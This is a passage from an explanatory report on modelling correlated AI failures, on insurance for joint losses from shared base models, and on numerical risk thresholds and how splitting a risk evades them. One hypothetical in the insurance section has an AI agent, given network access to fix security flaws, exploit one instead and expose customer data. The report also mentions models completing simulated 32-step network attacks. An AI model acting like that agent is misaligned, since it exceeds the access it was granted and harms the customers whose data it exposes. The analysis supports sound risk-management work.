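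Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. To get more estimates, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones and expressed more certainty. If they ran on the same base model, they would probably make the same errors too, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their estimates were right.

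The human estimates are also hard to check, because there is little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. Still, a number gives critics something definite to dispute. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and later figures show no increase, its makers can find out why. Nobody could test a prediction of "significantly" more damage this way. Regulators can also compare numbers with a limit. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

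### Adding up scenarios

In SaferAI's cyber study, the simulation combines the experts' estimates and the four factors within each scenario to produce an expected yearly damage. The nine results can be added even if the losses depend on each other, but the sum is the total expected damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every attack.

Overlap between scenarios makes the total too high, as it did for the leak of medical records that an assessor entered three times. A ransomware attack on a power company both extorts money and disrupts infrastructure, so it could easily be counted in two scenarios. SaferAI's way of choosing scenarios should reduce this problem, because each attack belongs to only one combination of attacker type, target and route.

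Omissions make the total too low, and they are harder to avoid. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can model every scenario. They want the chosen ones to represent enough of the possible harms to support a decision about releasing an AI model. But if the nine scenarios covered only half of the expected damage, their sum would be half the true figure, and none of the nine risk models would reveal the gap. An assessor could scale up the sum to compensate, but would have to guess how much is missing. The method also leaves out diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market.

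The estimates also share a source of error because they rely on the same kind of benchmark. If AI helps real attackers more than Cybench and BountyBench scores suggest, all the estimates could be too low. Unlike independent errors, this shared error would not partly cancel out when the estimates are added.

Even a correct sum would be only an average, so it would not show how likely several kinds of attack are to cause damage in the same year.

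### Vivid stories seem too likely

Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways relations could have come to be suspended.

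The faulty update scenario can lead to the same mistake. Ignored pages, short test documents and a single night for the switch make it easy to imagine, but each detail excludes other faults that would do just as much damage. The owner should estimate the probability of a broader event, such as any one fault that stops seven or more services, and can use the detailed story to work out how much damage such a fault would do.

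A memorable event can also draw attention away from duller ones. People who write about joint AI failures often mention the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not directly involve AI. A company that prepares only for another sudden outage may miss slower failures, such as an AI model that wrongly rejects a small share of valid insurance claims for two years.

### Why insurers care about claims that arrive together

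Insurers have reason to study such scenarios because they need enough capital to pay claims in a bad year, as well as premiums that cover average claims. Suppose an insurer has 500 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI-related claim and a maximum payout of $10 million. It expects five claims a year, or $50 million if each reaches the maximum. If the claims are independent, it will get more than 12 only about once in 500 years, so $120 million is nearly always enough. But if 300 of the customers use the same base model and a faulty update leads to a maximum claim from each, the insurer owes $3 billion.

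The insurer can work this out without a correlation, but it has to know which customers share a model. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that the University of St. Gallen and the insurer Zurich published in November 2026, explains why a list of suppliers isn't enough. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the university's researchers interviewed 50 experts, and the joint team distinguished two ways in which losses can spread:

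- Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all.
- Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic, even if no supplier has an outage.

The faulty update is an example of concentration. An example of correlation would be if the owner had moved five services to another developer's model, and both models misread the same new consumer law. Every service would keep running, and the loss would emerge slowly through complaints and lawsuits. A map of suppliers would have missed this shared weakness because it would have shown two separate providers.

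This use of "correlation" is narrower than the statistical one. Concentration also makes losses statistically correlated, and a copula would not distinguish it from correlation in the narrower sense. The distinction matters because a second supplier protects against an outage at the first but may do little about errors that both suppliers' models make.

The report also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The examples here apply the zones to the ten services.

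| Zone | Kind of risk | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses that people understand and existing insurance can in principle cover | One service pays wrong refunds for a day |
| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | A faulty base-model update |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways | Bad medical advice that nobody can trace to the model, its instructions or the patient's data |
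| 4 | Systemic risks whose scale and causes people can hardly determine in advance | AI agents from many companies set off losses that none would have caused alone |

A stress test is most useful in the second zone, where the cause is clear enough to describe and the main unknown is how far the loss spreads. In the fourth zone, an assessor can still assume a loss and check whether the company would survive it, but has little basis for estimating a probability or setting a price.

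According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report contains no estimates of how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. It is a collection of expert opinion, and 36 of the 50 people interviewed were Zurich executives. It can help a company look for shared weaknesses, but it lacks the estimates an insurer would need to work out how much capital to hold.

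### Other warnings, and a dissent

Several insurance brokers have given similar warnings. In March 2026 Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, published a white paper with MIT and the company Testudo. According to Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the paper argues that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that existing methods cannot easily model such losses. In November 2026 another broker, Aon, warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

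Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a conference session at which analysts from Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers. They did expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. Even if they are right about single points of failure, the St. Gallen and Zurich report could still be right about correlation, since separate systems can make similar errors without a single point of failure.

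Published loss figures are easier to find for similar events that don't involve AI. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. In 2023 Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, so companies and governments would bear most of such a loss. These figures give a sense of scale, but an AI failure could cost less if customers can switch models quickly, or more if errors go unnoticed for months.

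Insurers' own claims records may not fill the gap soon. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because other AI losses are hidden in cyber, liability and directors' insurance. An insurer that added up only its AI policies would therefore underestimate its exposure. For example, one faulty medical AI service could lead to claims from patients under a liability policy and from shareholders under a directors' policy.

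### What have insurers done about it?

Insurers have mostly kept covering AI-related losses under existing cyber policies while clarifying the wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies in August. QBE treats AI as an amplifier of known cyber risks. Its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

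The difficult cases have no conventional attacker. A company might give an AI agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might then exploit one and expose customer data. Many cyber policies assume a security event such as unauthorised access, but here the company granted the access itself. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and customer could dispute the claim (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

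Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for systemic events, in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations, and for agents that work as designed but make an expensive decision. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, opposes a broad exclusion because he says it could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

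A limit is less drastic than an exclusion. The insurer with 300 customers on one base model could cap its total payout for a single model fault at $600 million. Each customer would then receive $2 million instead of $10 million. The insurer would survive, but its customers would bear the remaining $2.4 billion in losses.

New policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover some of the gaps by insuring against specific AI problems, such as a model that performs worse than promised or invents facts. These policies are hard to price because there are few past claims. According to Gallagher Re, insurers without independent access to AI models may also charge extra for uncertainty, which would raise costs for everyone (Insurance Business, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). For the largest losses, the St. Gallen and Zurich report suggests that governments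 may have to share the risk, as some already do for terrorism and natural catastrophes. It lists rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable.

Most of these companies have a commercial interest in what they say. Testudo, Gallagher Re's partner, sells AI-specific insurance (The Royal Gazette, *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*), so it gains if customers believe their ordinary policies have gaps. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, which gives Marsh a reason to oppose broad exclusions. Insurers pay fewer claims if exclusions spread, but lose business if customers stop thinking a policy is worth buying. Because these interests conflict, the fact that companies on several sides take joint AI losses seriously carries some weight, but it isn't evidence of how large or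 likely those losses are.

For the owner of the ten services, the wording of an insurance policy can matter as much as its price. Suppose an insurer pays half the cost of each failure but excludes any fault that affects many users of one base model. Six separate failures in a year would cost the owner $300 million after insurance, while the faulty update would cost the full $1 billion. The owner may not recover much from the model's developer either, because vendors' contracts often cap their liability, as Hill and Pocock note in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*. An owner who subtracted expected insurance payments from each risk line would miss that the policy doesn't cover the joint failure.

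## When do the methods lead to different decisions about a catastrophic risk?

The owner of the ten services has several estimates of the same residual risk and must decide whether to keep the services running. The average loss is $10 million a year in all of the estimates, but they differ on how often many services fail together. Whether this difference changes the decision depends on the acceptance rule.

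### Acceptance rules

| Type of rule | Version for the ten services | Does joint failure matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss against benefit | The average loss is smaller than the profit | Only if joint failures cost extra |
| Cap on the probability of a given loss | Five or more failures in at most one year in 2,000 | Yes |
| Frequency curve | A separate limit for each number of failures | Yes |
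| Limit on expected shortfall | The average loss in the worst years stays below a set amount | Yes |
| Survival | No plausible event costs more than $600 million | Yes, but only whether it can happen, not how often |

Suppose the services earn $25 million a year before any failures. Under every method, this exceeds the expected loss, even if all ten always fail together. But the result also depends on whose losses count. The owner can pay at most $600 million, so in a $1 billion year other people bear $400 million. If all ten services always failed together, the owner's own expected loss would be only $6 million a year, less than if they failed separately.

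The cap on probability is the owner's actual rule. It is equivalent to a limit on Value at Risk, because it requires the 1-in-2,000-year loss to be no more than $400 million. Some regulators add a middle zone. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

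A frequency curve sets, for each number of deaths N, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Its slope determines how much extra weight large accidents get. The LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* describes US dam guidelines under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a stricter Dutch rule, under which such an accident must be 100 times rarer.

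These two slopes correspond to tail indices of 1 and 2, and they permit very different average numbers of deaths per year. Suppose that both limits allow one fatal accident every 1,000 years, and that a system sits exactly on the limit at every accident size up to the world's population. Under the gentler slope, it would kill about 0.023 people a year on average, and about two-fifths of those deaths would come from accidents that kill more than a million people. Under the Dutch slope, the average would be 0.0016, and such accidents would contribute almost nothing.

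The survival rule resembles what risk managers call risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. The strict form of the rule can be applied without probabilities, but somebody has to decide which events are plausible.

### The ten services under each method

| Method | Probability of five or more failures | Result against the 0.0005 limit | Loss above $600 million | Expected loss |
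|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.000000024 | Pass | 1 year in 855 billion | $10 million |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 0.00025 | Pass | 1 year in 58,000 | $10 million |
| Student t copula, correlation 0 | 0.0006 | Fail | 1 year in 30,000 | $10 million |
| Fault tree, beta factor 0.1 | 0.001 | Fail | 1 year in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Student t copula, correlation 0.3 | 0.003 | Fail | 1 year in 1,400 | $10 million |
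| Scenario of a faulty update | None; the event is assumed | Fails the survival rule, as $1 billion exceeds $600 million | Assumed | $10 million |

The expected loss in the last row comes from the ten risk lines, because the scenario has no probability of its own.

The choice between copulas and fault trees changes the decision only if the limit falls between their results. The risk would pass a limit of one year in 200 under all five probability models, but would pass a limit of one in 10,000 only under the model that assumes independence. The owner's limit of one in 2,000 falls between these two, so the decision depends on how the assessor models dependence, and nobody has the data to settle which way is right.

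Changing the rule can also change which model gives the highest risk. If the owner instead allowed a loss above $600 million in at most one year in 2,000, the services would pass by a wide margin under the uncorrelated t copula. The beta-factor model would replace the correlated t copula as the most pessimistic, because its common cause always takes down all ten services.

Expected shortfall gives a different order again. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $246 million under the Gaussian copula and $226 million under the beta factor, so a limit of $240 million would reject the Gaussian copula, which has fewer breaches, and accept the beta factor, which has more. This happens because the worst 1% includes many years with only two failures, which are more common under the Gaussian copula. In the worst 0.05% of years, the average loss is about $470 million under the Gaussian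 copula and $1 billion under the beta factor. An expected-shortfall limit therefore protects against ruin only if the average is taken over a small enough share of the worst years.

### Which safeguards to pay for

A method can also influence how the owner spends money on safety. For example, the fault tree for the three oversight layers that check refunds separates how often each layer fails from how often they fail together. Each layer misses 1% of fraudulent payments, and a tenth of those misses come from a blind spot in the base model.

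| Change | Fraudulent payments that pass all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| Halve every layer's miss rate, including shared misses | 0.0005 |
| Halve every layer's miss rate, but leave shared misses alone | 0.001 |
| Cut the beta factor from 0.1 to 0.02, with the same miss rates | 0.0002 |

Reducing the shared misses is the best of these changes, but an ordinary test wouldn't show the improvement because each layer would still miss 1% of payments. The same test would make the change in the third row look like a great success. A manager who rewarded teams for lower miss rates could therefore spend the whole budget without stopping any more fraud.

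Under the fault tree for the ten services, the owner could meet the limit by reducing the beta factor to just below 0.05, or by keeping it at 0.1 and cutting every service's failure probability to just below 0.5%. Under the t copula with a correlation of 0.3, halving the failure probabilities would still leave the risk at about 0.0013, more than twice the limit.

The fitted copula doesn't show whether a second base model or a separate monitor would lower the correlation, because it doesn't represent causes.

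The faulty-update scenario suggests other measures. The owner survives if the fault costs no more than $600 million, which means that at most six services fail at the usual cost, or that all ten fail at an average of $60 million or less. Staged updates could limit the failures to six if somebody noticed the fault in time. A fallback model, which the services could switch to when the main one fails, might bring the average cost down to $60 million.

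These measures don't all satisfy the same rules. If a fallback model cuts the cost of each failure to $50 million, the faulty update still causes ten failures but costs $500 million in total. The owner can survive that loss, but the company still breaks its limit on the frequency of events with five or more failures. If the company instead reduces the beta factor to 0.04, it meets that limit, but a faulty update would still cost $1 billion, which the owner could not survive.

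Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and argue that checking risk against a limit and choosing safeguards may need separate models. Checking a limit requires a cautious estimate of the total, while choosing safeguards requires an accurate model of the causes, and a rough total may be good enough. They add that two models can disagree about the total and still agree on which safeguard is best. For the ten services, though, the fault tree and the scenario could lead to different purchases, because the fault tree covers how often services fail together and the scenario covers how much a joint failure would cost.

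Jackson and colleagues also note that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, an assumption that is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has one of the most detailed official procedures for accepting risk. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act. Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the provider of an advanced model to set acceptance criteria and to proceed only if the model's "systemic risks" (possible large-scale harms) are acceptable.

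For each systemic risk, the provider normally defines risk tiers. These tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the provider may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a tier for hacking might begin when a model can take over a simulated company network without help.

The provider must also include a safety margin for three sources of error:

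- The danger may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may not work as well as expected, because someone gets around them or switches them off.

If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the provider must act before going further. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. One safeguard the Code suggests is staged access, which works much like staged updates and gives the model to a few vetted users first.

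The Code requires providers to justify why "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. But providers apply its acceptability criteria to one risk at a time, and Commitment 4 gives no method for combining the results. Capability tiers are also hard to combine. If a model is one tier below the limit for hacking and one below the limit for biological weapons, the tiers don't show whether its overall risk is acceptable. A provider could claim that the overall risk is acceptable because each individual risk is, but a regulator could reasonably reject that justification.

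A safety margin on each risk is a poor substitute for a model of dependence. Suppose the owner of the ten services assumes independence but doubles every failure probability. The probability of five or more failures is then about one in 1.35 million, still far below the limit. The independent model reaches the limit only if the owner multiplies each probability by almost eight. With a beta factor of 0.1, the company exceeds the limit even at the original probabilities.

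The Code doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must set this limit in advance, which at least makes it harder to raise it when a profitable model turns out to be too dangerous.

### Proposed limits

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from the capability thresholds that most developers use. A risk threshold limits how likely a given level of harm may be. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly probability of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than a certain amount. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern harm directly, but they are much harder to check. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability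 thresholds for decisions. They don't propose a numerical limit for AI.

Companies have been slow to adopt numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. OpenAI's "critical" level for biology mentions millions of deaths but not how likely they would have to be.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that there should be risk thresholds (1.07), but agreed less strongly that these should be quantitative or semi-quantitative (0.62). They were much more worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and firmly rejected letting AI companies set the limits alone (−1.43). In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National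 Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also call for democratic deliberation on acceptable levels of harm, and say that governments have not yet agreed on those levels.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific recent numbers. It estimates the harm that AI adds each year through cyberattacks by comparing expected harm with and without AI for each type of attack, then adding up the differences. Under its central assumptions, a developer of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut its effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create to meet a benchmark of $1 billion a year, and to 0.74% to meet one of $500 million. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of expected harm a year.

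Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They also recognise that the $1 billion benchmark doesn't match the law it comes from, California's SB 53. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum probability. A limit on expected yearly harm would treat 1,000 attacks that each cost $1 million, none of them catastrophic under the law, the same as a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack, because both come to $1 billion a year.

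Dependence between the stages of a single attack can affect that sum, although dependence between types of attack doesn't. Suppose an attack has three stages and each succeeds against half of all targets. If the stages succeed independently, the attack works against one target in eight. If every stage succeeds against the same poorly defended half, the attack works against one in two. Anterola and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities, which is correct in principle, but say that their model neglects correlation across stages.

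Their lowest proposed threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at all within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had crossed that threshold by April 2026.

According to OECD.AI's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants at the AI Action Summit warned against copying the much stricter numerical limits of other industries. AI developers lack the long accident records that support a claim such as one failure in a billion flight hours.

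### Splitting a risk to pass a limit

A company can sometimes pass a limit by dividing one large risk into smaller ones. Suppose the rule allows a loss above $600 million in at most one year in 2,000. With a beta factor of 0.1, the ten services fail, because a shared fault costs $1 billion about once in 1,000 years. The company then moves five services into a subsidiary. Neither company can now lose more than $500 million in a year, so both pass, even though all ten services still run on the same base model and the combined loss hasn't changed.

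Splitting can also happen without any intention to evade a rule. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of a catastrophic failure, the most the rule allows. If the failures are independent, one company fails about every 20 years. If the companies share a base model and always fail together, all 100 fail at once about every 2,000 years. The limit on each company permits both outcomes, and a regulator might well object to either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) names simultaneous failures across several models as one source of severe risk, which a separate limit on each model would not account for.

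Risks can also be split over time. AI developers often assess marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each new version is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk of the one before, twelve releases can all stay within the limit and still more than triple the original risk.

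One remedy is to set a limit for the total risk and divide it among the individual risks. Aviation regulators did this for system failures. They started with a target of at most one serious accident from such failures in 10 million flight hours, assumed that about 100 failure conditions could cause one, and gave each condition a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. If the list is complete and every condition meets its limit, the union bound guarantees that the total stays within the target, however the conditions depend on each other.

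Regulators can also merge separate limits. For commercial rocket launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration once allowed an average of 30 public casualties per million launches from each of three hazards. It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all hazards, as Koessler and colleagues describe. The new limit is slightly higher than the sum of the old ones, but a launch company can no longer gain by assigning risk to a different hazard.

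Expected casualties add, so a limit on them is easy to divide among hazards. A limit on very large losses is harder to divide, as the two subsidiaries show. A regulator would have to test the whole group together and, if unrelated companies use the same base model, test their combined losses too.

### Expected value and irreversible loss

The simplest way to stop companies from gaining by splitting a risk is to judge every risk by its expected value, since the total stays the same however a company divides it. Expected value also treats each life equally. Suppose one medical AI service causes ten separate deaths a year, while another causes none in most years but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5,000. The second kills five people a year on average, half as many as the first. A rule that gives extra weight to large accidents could still favour the first, and a health system that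 made many such choices would lose more lives over time.

The argument from long-run averages is weaker when a single loss can ruin the company. With a beta factor of 0.1, the owner has about a 2% chance of ruin over 20 years, and a ruined company has no later profits to offset the loss. A supporter of expected value can answer that the owner should count those lost profits as part of the loss. If they are worth $3 billion, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of ruin raises the expected loss from $10 million to $13 million a year. That is still below the $25 million that the services earn, so the owner would keep them running.

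This answer works if the loss has a finite value that people can roughly agree on. For human extinction, they would also have to decide how much weight to give all future generations. The expected value then depends mostly on that choice and on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. The average of a heavy-tailed loss similarly depends on the upper limit an assessor chooses.

Irreversible losses also leave no chance to learn. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and correct the estimate that was wrong. *upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that we should tolerate much less risk when everyone's lives are at stake and there are no second chances than we do for the collapse of a skyscraper. Koessler and colleagues also discuss a larger safety margin for irreversible harm. Having no chance to learn is a good reason for extra caution even for someone who values every life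 equally, because it concerns the consequences of being wrong about the probability.

However, refusing every possible irreversible loss would go too far. Almost any powerful AI model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, and so does withholding a model that could help prevent a pandemic. In practice, the survival rule has to ignore events below some probability. This turns it into a cap on probability and makes it vulnerable to splitting.

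A compromise is to give larger losses more weight without setting a sharp limit. If the owner counts a year with N failures as N² units of harm, one failure counts as 1 and ten at once count as 100. The average score per year is 0.11 under independence, 0.15 under the Gaussian copula, 0.20 under the beta factor and 0.27 under the correlated t copula. Calculating it requires only each service's failure probability and how often each pair fails together, which is less than the current rule requires. But the score is only about two and a half times as high under the correlated t copula as under independence, while the probability of five or more failures is over 100,000 times as high. Using this score would make the owner's decision less sensitive to the choice of copula, but would also give less protection against ruin.

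A loss can also be irreversible for a company but not for society. If the ten services ruin their owner, customers can eventually move to another provider. The owner would want a strict limit on the probability of ruin, but a regulator might reasonably judge the risk by its expected value, as long as that includes other people's losses. Society can't recover in a similar way if an AI model helps someone start a pandemic that kills millions, so it is easier to justify a strict cap on the combined probability of such a pandemic from all developers' models.

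## How much confidence can the final figure bear?

So far, each service's 1% failure probability has been treated as exact. In practice somebody has to estimate it, probably in the same way for all ten services. If the company's test set covers only half of the situations that cause serious failures, each service's true probability is about 2%, and the expected loss is $20 million a year instead of $10 million. Ten unrelated mistakes would partly cancel out in the total, but a mistake in the shared test set is a common cause that moves every risk line in the same direction.

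Doubt about a shared input also changes the probability of a bad year. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that each service has a failure probability of 0.5%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests were poor and the true probability is 5.5%. The average is still 1%, and the services fail independently in either case. The probability of five or more failures, however, is now about one in 100,000, roughly 400 times what it would be if each service were known to have a 1% failure probability. This is still within the owner's limit of one in 2,000, but an assessor who entered only the average would miss the increase.

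### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to a whole risk assessment. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

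Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000 if it is. The total is

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possible flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the total to about 6 in a million. Allowing for a flaw matters mainly when the estimate is very low, since a 1% chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

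Error rates that Ord and colleagues collected from other work support a 1% chance of a flaw only as a rough order of magnitude. One statistical model implied that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The support is only rough because many such errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion and none of these figures concerns risk assessments.

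A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. For the ten services, the theory might be that each service has a stable yearly failure probability, and the model might be a Gaussian copula. Entering the correlation between recorded failures where the formula needs the hidden correlation is a calculation error, and it made five or more failures look almost 700 times too rare.

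Ord and colleagues also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had estimated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Even if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out.

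The argument did have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean the activity is dangerous.

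### Is the correction only a guess?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. With an original estimate of one in a million and a 1% chance of a flaw, it largely determines the answer:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
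| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Leaving out the correction is also a guess. An assessor who reports one in a million as the total assumes that the risk is hardly any higher if the argument behind it fails. Doubt is more likely to raise an estimate that low than to lower it, because most alternatives are higher.

A decision-maker can also work backwards from the limit. If the highest acceptable risk is 5 in a million, the risk given a flaw has to be below about one in 2,500, and the decision-maker can ask whoever wants to go ahead to defend that figure. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. With an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people cannot avoid rough and contested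 probabilities when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

This reply shows that some correction is necessary, but it doesn't justify any particular one. An opponent of a project can pick one in 100 as easily as a supporter can pick one in a million. Ord and colleagues address the worry that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The second number therefore needs its own argument, based on how the harm could happen.

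For the ten services, the alternatives are more concrete. The Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3 puts the probability of five or more failures at 0.00025, which passes, and the t copula with the same correlation puts it at 0.003. If w is the chance that the t copula is the right one, the total is

0.00025 × (1 − w) + 0.003 × w

This reaches the limit of 0.0005 when w is 1/11. To meet the limit, the owner would have to be about 91% sure that the Gaussian copula is correct, and there is too little data on joint failures to justify that much confidence.

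A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a million if either is sound and one in 1,000 if neither is. If their flaws are independent, both fail with probability one in 10,000, and adding the second argument lowers the total risk from 11 to 1.1 in a million. If half of each argument's 1% chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, the total is still 6 in a million. Similarly, two oversight layers that share a blind spot reduce risk less than two independent layers would.

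### Experts who share sources

Many inputs to AI risk models come from experts. In a September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues see this partly as a way to make up for weak tests. A benchmark measures what an AI model can do in controlled conditions, but a risk model requires an estimate of how often real attackers using the AI model would succeed. In a typical procedure, such as SaferAI's for cyberattacks, experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. The assessor then combines the answers in a simulation.

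Experts usually find narrow questions easier, such as how often one step of an attack would succeed. But if they agree on every step and disagree on the total damage, they probably disagree about how the steps combine. An assessor who asks only about the steps would miss that disagreement, and the result would depend on the assessor's own model of how they combine.

Experts can also make the same mistakes. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, studied 28 panels whose members had also answered test questions with known answers. One panel had eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident disperses. The average correlation between the directions of their errors was about 0.55. All eight were wrong in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question.

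The formula for the effective number of AI judges gives a rough idea of what such a panel is worth:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.55) ≈ 1.6

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of experts would provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Experts on some panels are less correlated. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, though panels with few test questions may have had too little data to reveal dependence.

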